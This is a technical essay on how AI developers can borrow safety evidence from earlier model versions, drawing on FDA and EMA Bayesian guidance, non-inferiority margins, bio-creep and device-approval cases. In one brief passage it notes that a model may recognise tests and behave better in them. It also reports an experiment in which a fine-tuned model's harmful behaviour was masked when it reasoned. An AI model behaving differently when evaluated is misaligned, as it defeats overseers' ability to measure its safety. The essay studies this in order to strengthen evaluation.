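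Borrowing less from earlier versions makes an analysis more cautious, but it doesn't replace missing evidence. Without data from earlier versions, six failures in 300 tests cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below 2%. The developer has to test more, fix the problem or drop the claim.

Discounting also widens the prior without moving its centre. If engineers expect a change to make a harm more common, even a heavily discounted prior pulls the estimate towards the old, lower rate. They need to either add a bias term to shift the prior or not borrow from earlier versions at all.

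When the new results look better than the old ones, borrowing less from the old data makes the analysis less cautious. A version with the predecessors' true failure rate would pass all 300 tests about 8% of the time. If a dynamic method then discarded the predecessors' 51 failures, it would treat a lucky run as evidence of improvement. For safety claims, it may be wise to keep the weight given to unfavourable old data unless someone can explain why the new version should be safer.

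Dynamic methods offer the least protection when neither record contains any failures. In the earlier example, the old version had 27,000 clean conversations and the new one had 3,000. Suppose the analyst counts each old conversation as a tenth of a new one, then gives the resulting prior and a flat prior equal weight. After the new version's clean run, the weight on the prior from the old record rises from 0.5 to more than 0.999. Yet a new version that caused harm in 1 in 2,000 conversations would still have a 22% chance of producing 3,000 clean ones. Rules that reduce borrowing when the records conflict would not apply, because these records show no conflict. Only more observations of the new version, or tests designed to provoke the harm, could reveal the difference.

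## Controlling false reassurance when earlier evidence is used

Discounting and conflict checks limit how much earlier evidence can change an estimate. A release decision also needs a pass mark, and whoever sets it should know how often an unsafe version would pass.

### What borrowing does to the error rate

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a new version fails fewer than 2% of its tests. If the true failure rate is 2% or more and the version passes anyway, the result is *false reassurance*, which statisticians call a type I error. Holding back a safe version is a type II error, and the chance of passing a safe version is the test's *power*. An unsafe version is most likely to pass when its true failure rate is exactly 2%, so analysts calculate the type I error rate there.

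Let the rule be that a version passes if the posterior probability of a rate below 2% exceeds 0.975. With 300 tests and a flat prior, that probability is 0.984 after one failure and 0.941 after two, so the version may fail at most once. A version with a true rate of 2% does that well with probability

0.98³⁰⁰ + 300 × 0.02 × 0.98²⁹⁹ = 0.002 + 0.014 ≈ 1.7%.

The developer could instead use the earlier Beta(5.1, 594.9) prior, which counts each of the predecessors' 6,000 tests as a tenth of a new one. The posterior probability is then 0.984 after five failures and 0.969 after six, so the rule allows up to five. A version with a true failure rate of 2% passes 44% of the time.

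The developer gets something in return. A version exactly as safe as its predecessors, with a rate of 0.85%, would pass only 28% of the time without borrowing and passes 96% of the time with it. Other priors from the running example fall in between:

| Prior | Failures allowed in 300 | Version with a 2% rate passes | Version with a 0.85% rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, no borrowing | 1 | 1.7% | 28% |
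| Old tests count as a twentieth | 3 | 15% | 75% |
| Equal mixture of flat and one-tenth priors | 4 | 28% | 89% |
| Old tests count as a tenth | 5 | 44% | 96% |

The prior in the second row passes both of FDA's checks for excessive borrowing. It counts 300 old tests, compared with 300 new ones, and the claim's probability before testing is 96%, just under the 97.5% needed to pass. Yet its false reassurance rate is six times the 2.5% that drug trials conventionally allow. The mixture prior has an even higher rate, although it is dynamic.

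If the old tests counted in full, a version could fail 50 of its 300 tests and pass.

Much worse versions are easier to catch. A version with a true rate of 3% passes 11% of the time under the one-tenth prior and 0.1% of the time without borrowing.

### Why strict control cancels the gain

Raising the threshold from 0.975 to 0.9995 while keeping the borrowed prior brings the false reassurance rate back to 1.7%, but the 6,000 old tests then make no difference to any decision. Under the one-tenth prior, the posterior probability is 0.9997 after one failure and 0.9989 after two, so the new threshold allows at most one failure, as the old one did with the flat prior. A version as safe as its predecessors again passes 28% of the time.

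Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) prove in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that the same thing happens with every method of borrowing, including dynamic ones, wherever a *uniformly most powerful test* exists. Among all tests with the same type I error rate, this one gives every safe version its best chance of passing. Such a test exists for a pass-or-fail outcome compared with a fixed limit, and closely related tests exist for many two-group comparisons.

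At the same error rate, a borrowing method can match the power of the best test that ignores the old data, but can't exceed it. The old results are already fixed when the new tests begin, so any borrowing method amounts to a list of the new results that lead to a pass. With 300 tests, this is a list of failure counts. The most powerful list at a given error rate runs from zero up to some cut-off, which doesn't depend on the old data.

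Dynamic borrowing can still give false reassurance, because it adjusts only to the new version's observed results. An unsafe version sometimes does well in testing by chance. Its results then agree with the old record, and the method borrows from that record when it shouldn't.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues consider a trial of 40 children that aims to show a response rate above 20% and borrows data from 40 adults, 12 of whom responded to the treatment. Without borrowing, the trial needs 13 children to respond, and the type I error rate is 4.3%. A power prior at half weight, a robust mixture and a hierarchical model each lower the requirement to 12 children and raise the error rate to 8.8%. A power prior with a weight based on the data lowers it to 11 and raises the error rate to about 16%. When the team raised each method's threshold enough to bring the error rate back under 5%, all four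 methods again required 13 children to respond.

They also tried a deliberately silly method, which borrows from the adult data only if the children's response rate exactly equals the adults'. If 30 of 100 adults responded, controlling the error rate makes the trial a success when 12 children respond, a failure when 13 to 15 respond, and a success again when 16 or more respond.

However, borrowing could raise power without raising the error rate if the old data were still random and came from the same distribution as the new. That would mean treating both records as one experiment on one product, and a new version puts that assumption in doubt.

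Borrowing can look better than it is if an analyst compares power at different error rates. Kopp-Schneider (2025), in *Bayesian borrowing in clinical trial test decisions*, gives an example in which a trial adds outside data to its control group. Without borrowing, the trial has 78% power at an error rate of 2.5%, but with borrowing the error rate can reach 4.7%. A trial that accepted a 4.7% error rate without borrowing would have 86% power, so 86% is the fair comparison. In trials of this kind, power with borrowing is typically slightly lower than power without it at the same error rate. Borrowing raises power without raising the error rate in a "sweet spot" where the old and new control groups are very alike, but nobody knows in advance whether a trial is in it.

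### Which error rate matters

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to borrow from earlier evidence has to give up strict control of the type I error rate and judge the analysis some other way. They don't conclude that people should stop borrowing. The dispute is over whether giving up strict control is acceptable.

Under the one-tenth prior, an unsafe version passes 44% of the time. This rate is easy to confuse with how often a version that has passed is unsafe. FDA points out in its 2026 draft that a false positive in a Bayesian analysis refers to the second rate. If versions' true rates really followed the one-tenth prior, 92% of versions would pass, and only about 0.3% of those would have a rate of 2% or more. The figure is so low because only about 0.8% of all versions are unsafe under that prior.

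People who favour borrowing say the second question is the one a decision-maker faces. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) attributes this view to the biostatistician Frank Harrell, who argues that decisions need the probability that a claim is true given the data, and that forcing Bayesian rules to meet long-run error rates confuses the two. FDA's draft makes the related point that a developer who borrows has already assumed the old evidence is relevant, so it is inconsistent to then judge the prior by what would happen if it were wrong.

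A compromise is to average the type I error rate over the unsafe versions that are plausible under the prior, instead of taking the worst case. In the running example, this lowers the rate from 44% to about 35%, because some of those versions are worse than 2% and easier to catch, but many unsafe versions would still pass.

Critics reply that all these reassuring figures come from the prior, which is what is in dispute. Suppose one release in five has a failure rate of 2% and the rest match their predecessors. Then about 10% of the versions that pass under the one-tenth prior are unsafe, rather than 0.3%. Without borrowing, 1.5% of the versions that pass would be unsafe. Scott Evans, a biostatistician at George Washington University, and his co-authors object to FDA's draft on broader grounds. They argue that wider use of Bayesian methods could compromise the safeguards that make trial results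 reliable and replicable, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

For AI versions, the sceptics' argument currently seems stronger. An averaged error rate is persuasive when a long series of releases shows that large changes are rare. But AI lineages are short, and some safety metrics have changed more than tenfold between consecutive releases, so it is hard to defend a prior that gives an unsafe version less than a 1% chance.

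Developers can also often avoid the dispute by running more tests. With 1,000 tests of the new version and a flat prior, the rule allows 11 failures. A version with a 2% failure rate passes about 2% of the time, and one with a 0.85% failure rate passes about 85% of the time. Developers can run this many tests of ordinary chat, so the case for borrowing earlier evidence is stronger for long agent tasks, which are harder to test in large numbers.

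### How FDA's position changed

In its 2010 guidance on medical devices, the FDA asked applicants to report the type I error rate of any Bayesian design. It aimed for "reasonable control" of that rate and said it might accept a less stringent level when good prior information existed. It would decide how far to relax the level case by case, based mainly on its confidence in that information.

FDA asked applicants to estimate the false-approval rate by simulation. They set the true event rate at the borderline where the device should not be approved, simulate the whole trial many times with the planned prior, and count how often it succeeds. If the false-approval rate is too high, they can raise the posterior threshold, enlarge the trial, discount the old data or cap the number of patients borrowed. FDA also listed changes to the calculation itself, including the averaging described above.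 It was more willing to accept an inflated false-approval rate when the inflation came from a large amount of valid earlier data than when it came from a poor choice of studies, and it considered how serious a wrong approval would be.

FDA acknowledged the conflict in a 2018 draft guidance, saying that conventional error control "generally limits or completely eliminates the benefits of borrowing". Kopp-Schneider and colleagues quote this guidance and also cite epilepsy trials in which FDA accepted historical controls even though the type I error rate could reach 100%.

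The January 2026 draft, which covers drugs and biological products, goes further and sets out three ways to choose a success criterion.

*Calibrated error rates.* The applicant chooses the posterior threshold that keeps the overall type I error rate at a set level, typically 2.5%. FDA suggests this for trials that use Bayesian methods to adapt mid-trial or that have uninformative priors. Most Bayesian trials at FDA have used this approach so far, according to Berry Consultants' *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance*.

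If the prior accurately summarizes what was known beforehand, FDA can use the posterior probability directly. A posterior probability of 0.98 that a drug works then means a 0.02 chance that it doesn't, and FDA can decide whether that is small enough. This approach is meant for borrowing outside data. The applicant and FDA have to agree that calibration isn't needed, and the prior has to reflect the outside data accurately and comprehensively.

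In decision analysis, the threshold depends on how bad each of the two errors is relative to the other. If releasing an unsafe version is R times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should release only when the probability that the version is safe exceeds R/(R + 1). A threshold of 0.975 corresponds to R = 39, and the 0.9995 needed for strict control in the running example corresponds to an R of about 2,000. Some harms may well justify that ratio, but the developer should choose it deliberately and say so.

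For trials that aren't calibrated, FDA wants applicants to separate the *analysis prior*, which goes into the final calculation, from *design priors*, which describe the scenarios in which the applicant tests the method beforehand. These scenarios should include pessimistic ones. The earlier calculation, in which one release in five was unsafe, used a pessimistic design prior. Design priors are probably the most useful part of the draft for AI developers, because testing with them shows how the rule performs when the analysis prior is wrong.

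FDA also now recommends against using type I error inflation to measure how much an analysis borrows, partly because dynamic methods borrow little when the new data are incompatible with the prior. This holds when the conflict is large, but 28% of versions at the 2% limit still pass with the mixture prior in the table. An AI developer can accept FDA's point and still report the error rate, because it measures how often versions at the limit pass.

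FDA's device centre has not adopted the 2026 draft, and some recent experience suggests it is more comfortable with designs that control the type I error rate, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*.

### Comments, and the European position

FDA asked for comments by 13 March 2026. *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes broad support and many requests for detail. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, wanted FDA to say when it expects calibration and when calibration is optional. The cancer researchers' association AACR (2026) asked for much the same. The drugmaker EMD Serono wanted confirmation that companies may use Bayesian methods for safety analyses in late-stage trials. The American Academy of Pediatrics was more cautious and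 asked that any borrowing of adult data be justified case by case, because such data may suit a teenager much better than a small child.

The guidance was still a draft when Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) featured it in June, and FDA does not appear to have finalized it by early December.

European regulators are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency (EMA)'s *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) acknowledges that the agency's position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials is unclear. It leaves open how to deal with the loss of type I error control when a trial borrows information, and which other error rates might be acceptable. EMA plans to publish a draft reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028. EFSPI (2026) reports that type I error remained an important concern at a May 2026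 meeting between EMA and industry statisticians, and that the advice was to settle the scientific reason for borrowing before discussing methods.

EMA also notes that several analyses may reuse the same prior information. AI developers should expect this, because one well-tested version could support the next four releases. If its record is wrong, perhaps because the grader missed a kind of failure, all four assessments will be wrong.

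### Fixing the analysis before the results

Every error rate above holds only if the developer chose the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise the real rate can be much higher, and nobody can calculate it.

The choice of sources can change whether a version passes. In the running example, the new version failed 6 of 300 tests and doesn't pass under the one-tenth prior, which includes all three predecessors. But the developer could use only version B, which had the fewest failures (14 in 2,000), on the plausible ground that its training was the most similar, and count each of its tests as 0.3 of a new one. The prior would still carry the weight of 600 tests, but it would become Beta(4.2, 595.8). The posterior probability after six failures would be 0.983, and the version would pass. If this had been the rule from the start, it would have passed a version with a 2% failure rate 61% of the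 time.

FDA's remedy is for the applicant to set the standards for including a source before searching for sources. The applicant then evaluates all the relevant evidence, including unfavourable results, and lists what it left out and why. FDA adds that settling the details of borrowing before seeing the results of the trials to be borrowed from can help.

AI developers can rarely do that, because they have known the earlier models' results for months. The nearest substitute is probably a standing rule that applies to every release, whether or not it helps. For example, the rule could be to include results from every version released in the past 18 months that took the same test. A developer that changes the rule should have to explain why before testing begins.

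Developers face a similar temptation with old tests. FDA recommends reanalysing earlier data with the new trial's methods where possible, but warns that this risks fitting the analysis to lucky results. A developer who rescores old conversations with a new grader should therefore finalise the grader first and keep the new scores whether they are better or worse.

Changing the analysis afterwards can also give false reassurance. FDA's 2010 guidance advises against switching between Bayesian and conventional methods once a trial has begun, because a switch that produces a more favourable result is hard to justify. A developer who tries every prior in the table and reports the one that passes has in effect used the most lenient prior.

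Retesting also raises the chance of false reassurance. If a version with a 2% rate gets three attempts, each with 300 fresh tests, its chance of passing at least once rises from 1.7% to 5% without borrowing and from 44% to 83% with the one-tenth prior. FDA expects drug trials to have success criteria for every point at which they could stop early. AI developers have more opportunities to repeat a test because they can run one overnight.

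### What to write down before testing

The following list adapts FDA's documentation requirements to a new AI version. A developer would complete it for each harm.

1. The claim: the definition of the harm, the highest acceptable rate, the kinds of conversation or task it covers, and the posterior probability needed to pass.
2. The rule for including earlier versions and tests, followed by everything that met it, everything left out, and the reasons.
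3. What changed since each included version, and whether the people who made the changes expect this harm to rise or fall.
4. The exact prior, with the reason for the amount of discounting, the effective sample size, and the probability of the claim before any new tests.
5. The number of new tests, how testers will choose them, and how many retests or alternative candidates the developer will allow.
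6. The pass mark as a plain count, such as "at most three failures in 300". This is the easiest item for an outsider to check and the hardest to reinterpret later.
7. The chance of passing at several true rates, including the limit itself, with and without borrowing, and under at least one pessimistic design prior.
8. The size of conflict between old and new results that will stop the borrowing.
9. The other analyses that the developer will report whatever they show, including one that ignores the predecessors.
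10. The grader, software versions, code and random seeds.
11. What happens if the version fails.

Drug companies send a plan like this to FDA before the trial, and FDA's statisticians can rerun the calculations. For a new AI version, company staff outside the release team could do the checking. They can see all the records, but their employer wants to release the model. An outside evaluator such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute could hold a dated copy of the plan and recompute items 4, 6 and 7 from a few counts, which takes minutes and requires no access to the model. It could also run some of the new tests itself.

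Item 2 is harder to check from outside, because an evaluator can't tell whether an earlier version with embarrassing results has been left out without seeing the developer's full log of tests. Commenters on FDA's draft noted that even drug companies can't always hand over raw data. A regulator with the power to demand those logs could check best. Failing that, the developer could publish the inclusion rule and a list of every version it has tested, so that a gap would at least be visible.

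## Testing that a new version is no worse than its predecessor

The methods so far use the old version's record to estimate the new version's rate of harm. A developer can instead run both versions on the same tests, show that the new one is at most slightly worse, and let the old record stand with a small allowance. If the new version's rate is at most δ higher than the old one's, then

p_new ≤ p_old + δ

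The old version's record supplies p_old, and the comparison supplies δ, the *non-inferiority margin*. Littlewood and colleagues note that the FDA clears some medical devices by comparing them with one already on the market, and that French railway law requires changes to leave safety "at least equivalent". The EU's code of practice for AI has a similar test for "similarly safe or safer" models.

### Setting the margin

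The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers trials meant to show that a treatment doesn't cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction. Such a trial succeeds only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin, which is the largest increase considered acceptable. A treatment whose true increase in risk equals the margin passes 2.5% of the time.

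Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence than showing non-inferiority. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives the example of an update that scores 0.20 lower than the old model, when the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. A rule that releases the update unless the test detects harm would release it 56% of the time, compared with 0.08% for a rule that requires proof of non-inferiority.

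The European agency wants applicants to fix the margin in advance and justify it by how much extra risk would be acceptable. It recommends consulting experts or patients' representatives. If no feasible trial could rule out a meaningful loss, the applicant should say so rather than adopt an "arbitrary achievable margin". For an AI model, specialists in the harm and people exposed to it should set the margin, preferably with an outside evaluator's agreement. The release team should not set it, because the choice of margin affects the team's schedule.

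Each harm needs its own margin. A margin of one percentage point may be tolerable for a minor factual error. For a harm that the old version causes once in 10,000 conversations, the same margin would allow the new version to cause it in about 1 in 99.

### A paired comparison

Suppose a tester gives both versions the same 2,000 prompts:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 1,928 | 20 |
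| Old version fails | 12 | 40 |

Only the 32 prompts on which the versions disagree affect the difference:

difference = (20 − 12) / 2,000 = 0.4 percentage points

standard error = √(20 + 12 − (20 − 12)²/2,000) / 2,000 ≈ 0.283 points

upper limit = 0.4 + 1.96 × 0.283 ≈ 0.95 points

The new version meets a 1-point margin but not a 0.5-point margin. It may still be as safe as the old one, because the interval starts at −0.15 and so includes zero. If the two versions are equally safe and their results differ this often, about 5,000 prompts would give an 80% chance of meeting the 0.5-point margin. If the new version is 0.4 points worse, the same chance would require about 125,000 prompts.

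Pairing helps because both versions are given the same easy and hard prompts, so the 40 shared failures cancel out. If each version had been given its own 2,000 prompts and failed just as often, the standard error would be 0.52 points and the upper limit 1.42, which exceeds even the 1-point margin. Matching the paired test's precision without pairing would take about 6,800 prompts per version. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable.

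The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked most questions in six paraphrases but counted each question once in the statistics. Kaplan also ran a *null test*, which compares two samples of answers from the same model and should show no difference. Kaplan cites earlier findings that a model disagreed with its own previous answers 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. In the example, the versions disagree on 1.6% of prompts, so randomness might explain every disagreement. The interval already allows for this randomness, but a tester should repeat the prompts behind the 20 new failures before treating them as real regressions.

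When an AI model grades the answers, its errors largely cancel out in the comparison if it treats both versions alike, but not if the new version misbehaves in ways the grader can't recognise.

A version can be much safer on average and still fail where its predecessor didn't. Sheng and Lu (2026) call such cases *negative flips* in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Suppose 200 of 2,000 prompts fail only on the old version and seven fail only on the new one. The new version would pass any sensible margin, but someone should still read those seven cases. Averaging across harms can also hide changes. In a preliminary run by Kaplan, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour didn't change, although two of the seven clearly did.

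### When the test can't tell the versions apart

A paired result applies only to the kinds of prompt in the test. If none of the 2,000 prompts requires the model to handle money, the result is not evidence about fraud. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of prompts, to keep comparisons consistent, and on a fresh set that differs from earlier data, to guard against an update that does well only on familiar prompts.

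*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) proposes a way to look for unexpected side effects of model updates. Before making an update, the developer describes which inputs it should affect and commits to that description by publishing a digital fingerprint of it. Testers then measure how often the model's decisions change on inputs outside the description. They don't need to know the right answers, because they are only comparing two models. But even if few decisions change, some of those changes could be very harmful.

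The European agency stresses *assay sensitivity*, a trial's ability to detect a difference that exists. Poor sensitivity makes treatments look alike, which increases false successes in a non-inferiority trial but not in a trial meant to show that one treatment is better. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A chatbot service that silently sends some test prompts to the other version would likewise make the two versions look more alike.

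Kaplan's experiments show how an AI test can lose sensitivity. He fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved indistinguishably from a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share increased. Testers should therefore compare versions in every setting that users can choose. They can also include a deliberately worsened model. If the test can't distinguish it from the original, the test provides little evidence that a new version is no worse.

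### How small losses add up

If each of ten successive versions is allowed to be 0.5 points worse than the one before, the last could be 5 points worse than the original even though every version passed its comparison. Medical statisticians call this *bio-creep*. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which the next generation is tested.

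A lineage is unlikely to lose the full 0.5 points at every update, since a version that is 0.5 points worse rarely passes. Versions with smaller losses pass easily, especially in large tests. With 20,000 prompts and the same rate of disagreement as before, a version that is 0.2 points worse would meet a 0.5-point margin about 92% of the time, and ten such updates would add up to a loss of 2 points.

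In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a manufacturer whose updates to a diagnostic model each worsened one measure and improved another by half as much. When the approval policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, the share of ill patients detected fell from 0.788 to 0.715. When each update had to be acceptable compared with every earlier approved version, the share fell only to 0.778.

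Comparing each update only with the first version also prevented that decline, but it did badly in a simulation where updates improved at first and then fluctuated, because later versions could lose most of the gains and still pass a comparison with the weak original. The final detection rate was 0.749, compared with 0.799 when updates had to match all earlier approved versions.

There is some evidence of bio-creep outside simulations. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of registered and published trials, concluded that margins don't prevent treatments from getting worse on average. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* found that trials comparing heart stents or valves often used very wide margins, allowing more than 1.5 times the comparator's risk.

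An AI developer should compare each new version with both its immediate predecessor and a fixed early version, and replace the fixed version only when a later one is clearly safer. In the example of 0.2-point losses, the third update would be 0.6 points worse than the fixed version and would almost certainly fail that comparison. The developer has to keep the fixed version able to run, because they can rescore its saved answers to old prompts but can't use them to see how it would handle new ones.

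### Conservative Bayesian inference

Paired tests help little when a harm is so rare that neither version shows it. Software reliability researchers face this problem with reactor protection systems and self-driving cars, and some use *conservative Bayesian inference*. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete prior, most of which the assessor can't justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs and takes the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with them.

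*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) applies this to an old version A and a new version B. The assessor supplies θ, the confidence that each version meets a demanding engineering goal ε, and φ, the confidence that B is no worse than A. A and B have completed n_A and n_B runs respectively, all without failure. The paper's theorems give the minimum confidence that B's failure rate is at or below a required limit p.

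In one example, a company wants 95% confidence that its self-driving car has no more than one fatal event per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate. The goal ε is 100 times stricter, and θ is 0.9. Without a predecessor, the most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the limit, so after n clean miles

confidence = 0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − ε)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ]

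This reaches 0.95 when n ≈ ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or 75.5 million miles, the figure that Salako and colleagues report.

Now suppose there is a predecessor, and the company is 95% confident that the new situation is no worse (φ = 0.95). Writing L(x, y) for (1 − x)^n_A × (1 − y)^n_B, the minimum confidence is very nearly

0.85 L(ε, ε) / [0.85 L(ε, ε) + 0.05 L(0, p) + 0.05 L(p, p)]

Solving this for 95% confidence gives the following figures:

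| Clean miles before the change | Clean miles needed after it |
|---|---|
| No predecessor | 75.5 million |
| 75.5 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 7.55 billion | 87.5 million |

In the last row, an excellent old record makes the new version harder to approve. This counterintuitive result follows from the term 0.05 L(0, p), which represents a 5% chance that the old version is almost perfect while the new one is just over the limit. Each clean mile in the old record makes this combination more credible, because it makes an almost perfect old version more credible. The assessor's 95% confidence applied overall, so the new version could still be worse precisely when the old one is excellent.

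Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this effect with a stronger assumption, *unconditional improvement*. The assessor must have confidence φ that B is no worse, whatever A's true failure rate is. As A's clean record grows without limit, the minimum confidence in B approaches

φ(1 − ε)^n_B / [φ(1 − ε)^n_B + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n_B]

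This is the formula for a version without a predecessor, with φ in place of θ. However long the old version's clean record, it can guarantee a starting confidence of at most φ in an untested successor, and only testing the successor can raise the guarantee above φ.

### Where confidence in "no worse" could come from

For an AI model, the strongest case for a high φ is probably an added safeguard. Salako and colleagues give the example of a second safety monitor that can also trigger a shutdown, so the new system fails only where the old one would have. An output filter that can block replies but not change them is similar, provided the developer leaves the model and its other safeguards unchanged. Some doubt remains because users may rephrase a blocked request until they get a worse reply that the filter misses.

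Fixing known faults or using a better training method is weaker grounds for believing that the new version is no worse. Salako and colleagues suggest basing φ, the probability that it is no worse, on how often similar changes have made things worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* compares old and new versions within model families on the same 40 scenarios, and such results could supply that history. If half of the earlier updates had made a harm more common, φ for that harm would be 0.5. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, the new version would then need almost 30,000 clean conversations for 95% confidence, even if the old version had an unlimited clean record. That is about as many as the rule of three requires without evidence from a predecessor. With φ = 0.9, it would need about 7,500.

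Stress tests can also support φ if they contain more of the difficult inputs than real use does and the system fails equally often on a given type of input in both settings. The second condition does not hold if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't by itself justify a high φ, because the test allows a margin and "no worse" here does not. In the paired example, the new version met the 1-point margin, but with 20 new failures against 12 old ones and a flat prior, the probability that it is truly no worse is only about 8%.

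φ also covers only one change. If an assessor is 95% confident about each of ten successive updates, and the doubts are independent, the confidence that none of them made things worse is only 60%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues leave the problem of combining experience across several changes to future work.

The formulas also treat each run as independent. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims. Failures in test conversations generated from the same template may be correlated.

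## Borrowing between device generations: accepted cases and failures

Medical device manufacturers and the FDA have been judging for decades whether a new version of a device is no worse than the last. In some applications, a statistician uses a formula to combine earlier data with new data. Far more often, the manufacturer argues that the new device resembles an old one, and nobody calculates how much weight to give the old device's record.

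### Why devices seemed suited to borrowing

In its 2010 guidance, FDA notes that most devices act physically on the tissue they touch, whereas a swallowed drug travels through the whole body. When an effect stays in one place, an engineer has a fair chance of predicting how a design change could alter it. Manufacturers also tend to revise existing devices, so a new generation usually has a predecessor with clinical data, and many devices have been used overseas. When this earlier information is good, FDA may accept a smaller or shorter trial.

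FDA says only that local effects can "sometimes" be predictable when modifications are minor, and it sets no threshold for "minor". In practice, the engineers' test described earlier has to be applied to each outcome separately, because a change such as a thinner wire might be minor for infection but major for breakage.

FDA also says the manufacturer should agree with the agency before the trial on which earlier data to use and on the statistical model, because changing either later may undermine the result. Even then, an outside advisory panel may question the choice. Acceptable sources include overseas trials, patient registries, pilot studies and clinical data on "very similar products", although a competitor may own the data and refuse to share them. FDA also wants a minimum amount of new data, partly to check that the earlier data were appropriate and partly to give doctors experience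 with the device.

Formal borrowing of this kind is only part of the Bayesian work on devices. *Bayesian approaches in medical device clinical trials*, a 2011 paper on regulatory examples, attributes the growth of these methods mainly to the appeal of Bayesian trial designs and only partly to the availability of earlier data. Older devices more often influence a decision by setting the standard a new one must meet. *Nonconcurrent Control Use in FDA Approval of High-Risk Medical Devices* examined 88 high-risk therapeutic devices that the FDA approved between 2019 and 2023. For 52 of them, at least one main analysis compared the device with past patients or a fixed performance target.

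### Two families of coronary stents

A coronary stent is a small metal tube that holds a narrowed heart artery open. Many stents also release a drug that stops tissue from growing back over them, so their action isn't purely physical.

Biotronik's Orsiro stent carries its drug in a polymer that the body absorbs. Abbott's Xience, the stent it was compared with, has a permanent polymer (American College of Cardiology, *Safety and Effectiveness of the Orsiro Sirolimus Eluting Coronary Stent System*, 2017). FDA's summary of the application, reproduced in Innolitics' *ORSIRO Sirolimus Eluting Coronary Stent System*, describes a trial in which 884 patients received Orsiro and 450 received Xience. The main outcome combined cardiac deaths, heart attacks involving the treated artery and repeat procedures at the treated spot, all within a year. Orsiro's rate could be at most 3.85 percentage points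 higher than Xience's.

Biotronik added data from two earlier trials of 575 and 452 patients, discounting the first by 20% and the second by 30%. It also included bias terms with a standard deviation of 0.3, equal to the smaller τ in the running example. If the bias terms were independent, the 683 earlier Orsiro patients carried about as much weight as 200 new ones.

The company expected 89% power if both stents had a failure rate of 7%, compared with about 74% from the new patients alone. But Orsiro did better than expected, and the trial didn't need the borrowed data. The combined analysis estimated failure rates of 6.3% for Orsiro and 8.9% for Xience, with a 100% probability that Orsiro met the margin. In the new trial alone, the rates were 6.2% and 9.6%, which would also have easily met the margin.

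Borrowing weakened the case for the stronger claim that Orsiro was better than Xience. Biotronik tested this claim after the trial had succeeded, using the same 97.5% probability threshold. With a flat prior, the new data alone would give a probability of about 98%. Including the earlier trials lowered it to 96.9%, so the claim failed.

All three trials used earlier versions of Orsiro, with a previous coating. The discounts and bias terms allowed for differences between the trials, but not between the stents tested and the one FDA approved. Engineers dealt with that difference separately by testing the final coating in pigs, measuring how quickly it released the drug, how the polymer broke down and how the surrounding tissue responded. They did this partly to link laboratory measurements of drug release to what happened in a living artery. FDA approved the stent in 2019, when some three-year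 results from the pigs were still pending.

The Orsiro application also shows why complaints are a poor substitute for trial data. Biotronik had sold more than 1.5 million of the stents abroad and received 1,204 complaints, a rate of 0.077%. The trial's failure rate, which counted deaths, heart attacks and repeat procedures, was about 80 times higher. Most of those events would never have led anyone to complain about the stent.

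In 2015, FDA approved an Abbott application that borrowed evidence across the whole Xience stent family. Abbott sought to add patients with diabetes to the approved uses of every version from XIENCE V (2008) to XIENCE Alpine (2014). According to FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *XIENCE PRIME/LL, XPEDITION, XPEDITION SV,LL, AND ALPINE EVEROLIMUS ELUTING CORONARY STENT SYSTEM*, XIENCE PRIME had the same drug coating as XIENCE V, with "minor differences" in the stent and delivery system. The delivery system changed again in Xpedition and Alpine.

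Abbott used 949 patients from its own trials as prior information and 290 from two hospital registries as new data. The target was a one-year failure rate below 14.8%. These were the results for patients with a known outcome:

| Source | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT IV | 34 of 433 | 7.9% |
| SPIRIT PRIME | 14 of 119 | 11.8% |
| XIENCE V USA, first phase | 13 of 178 | 7.3% |
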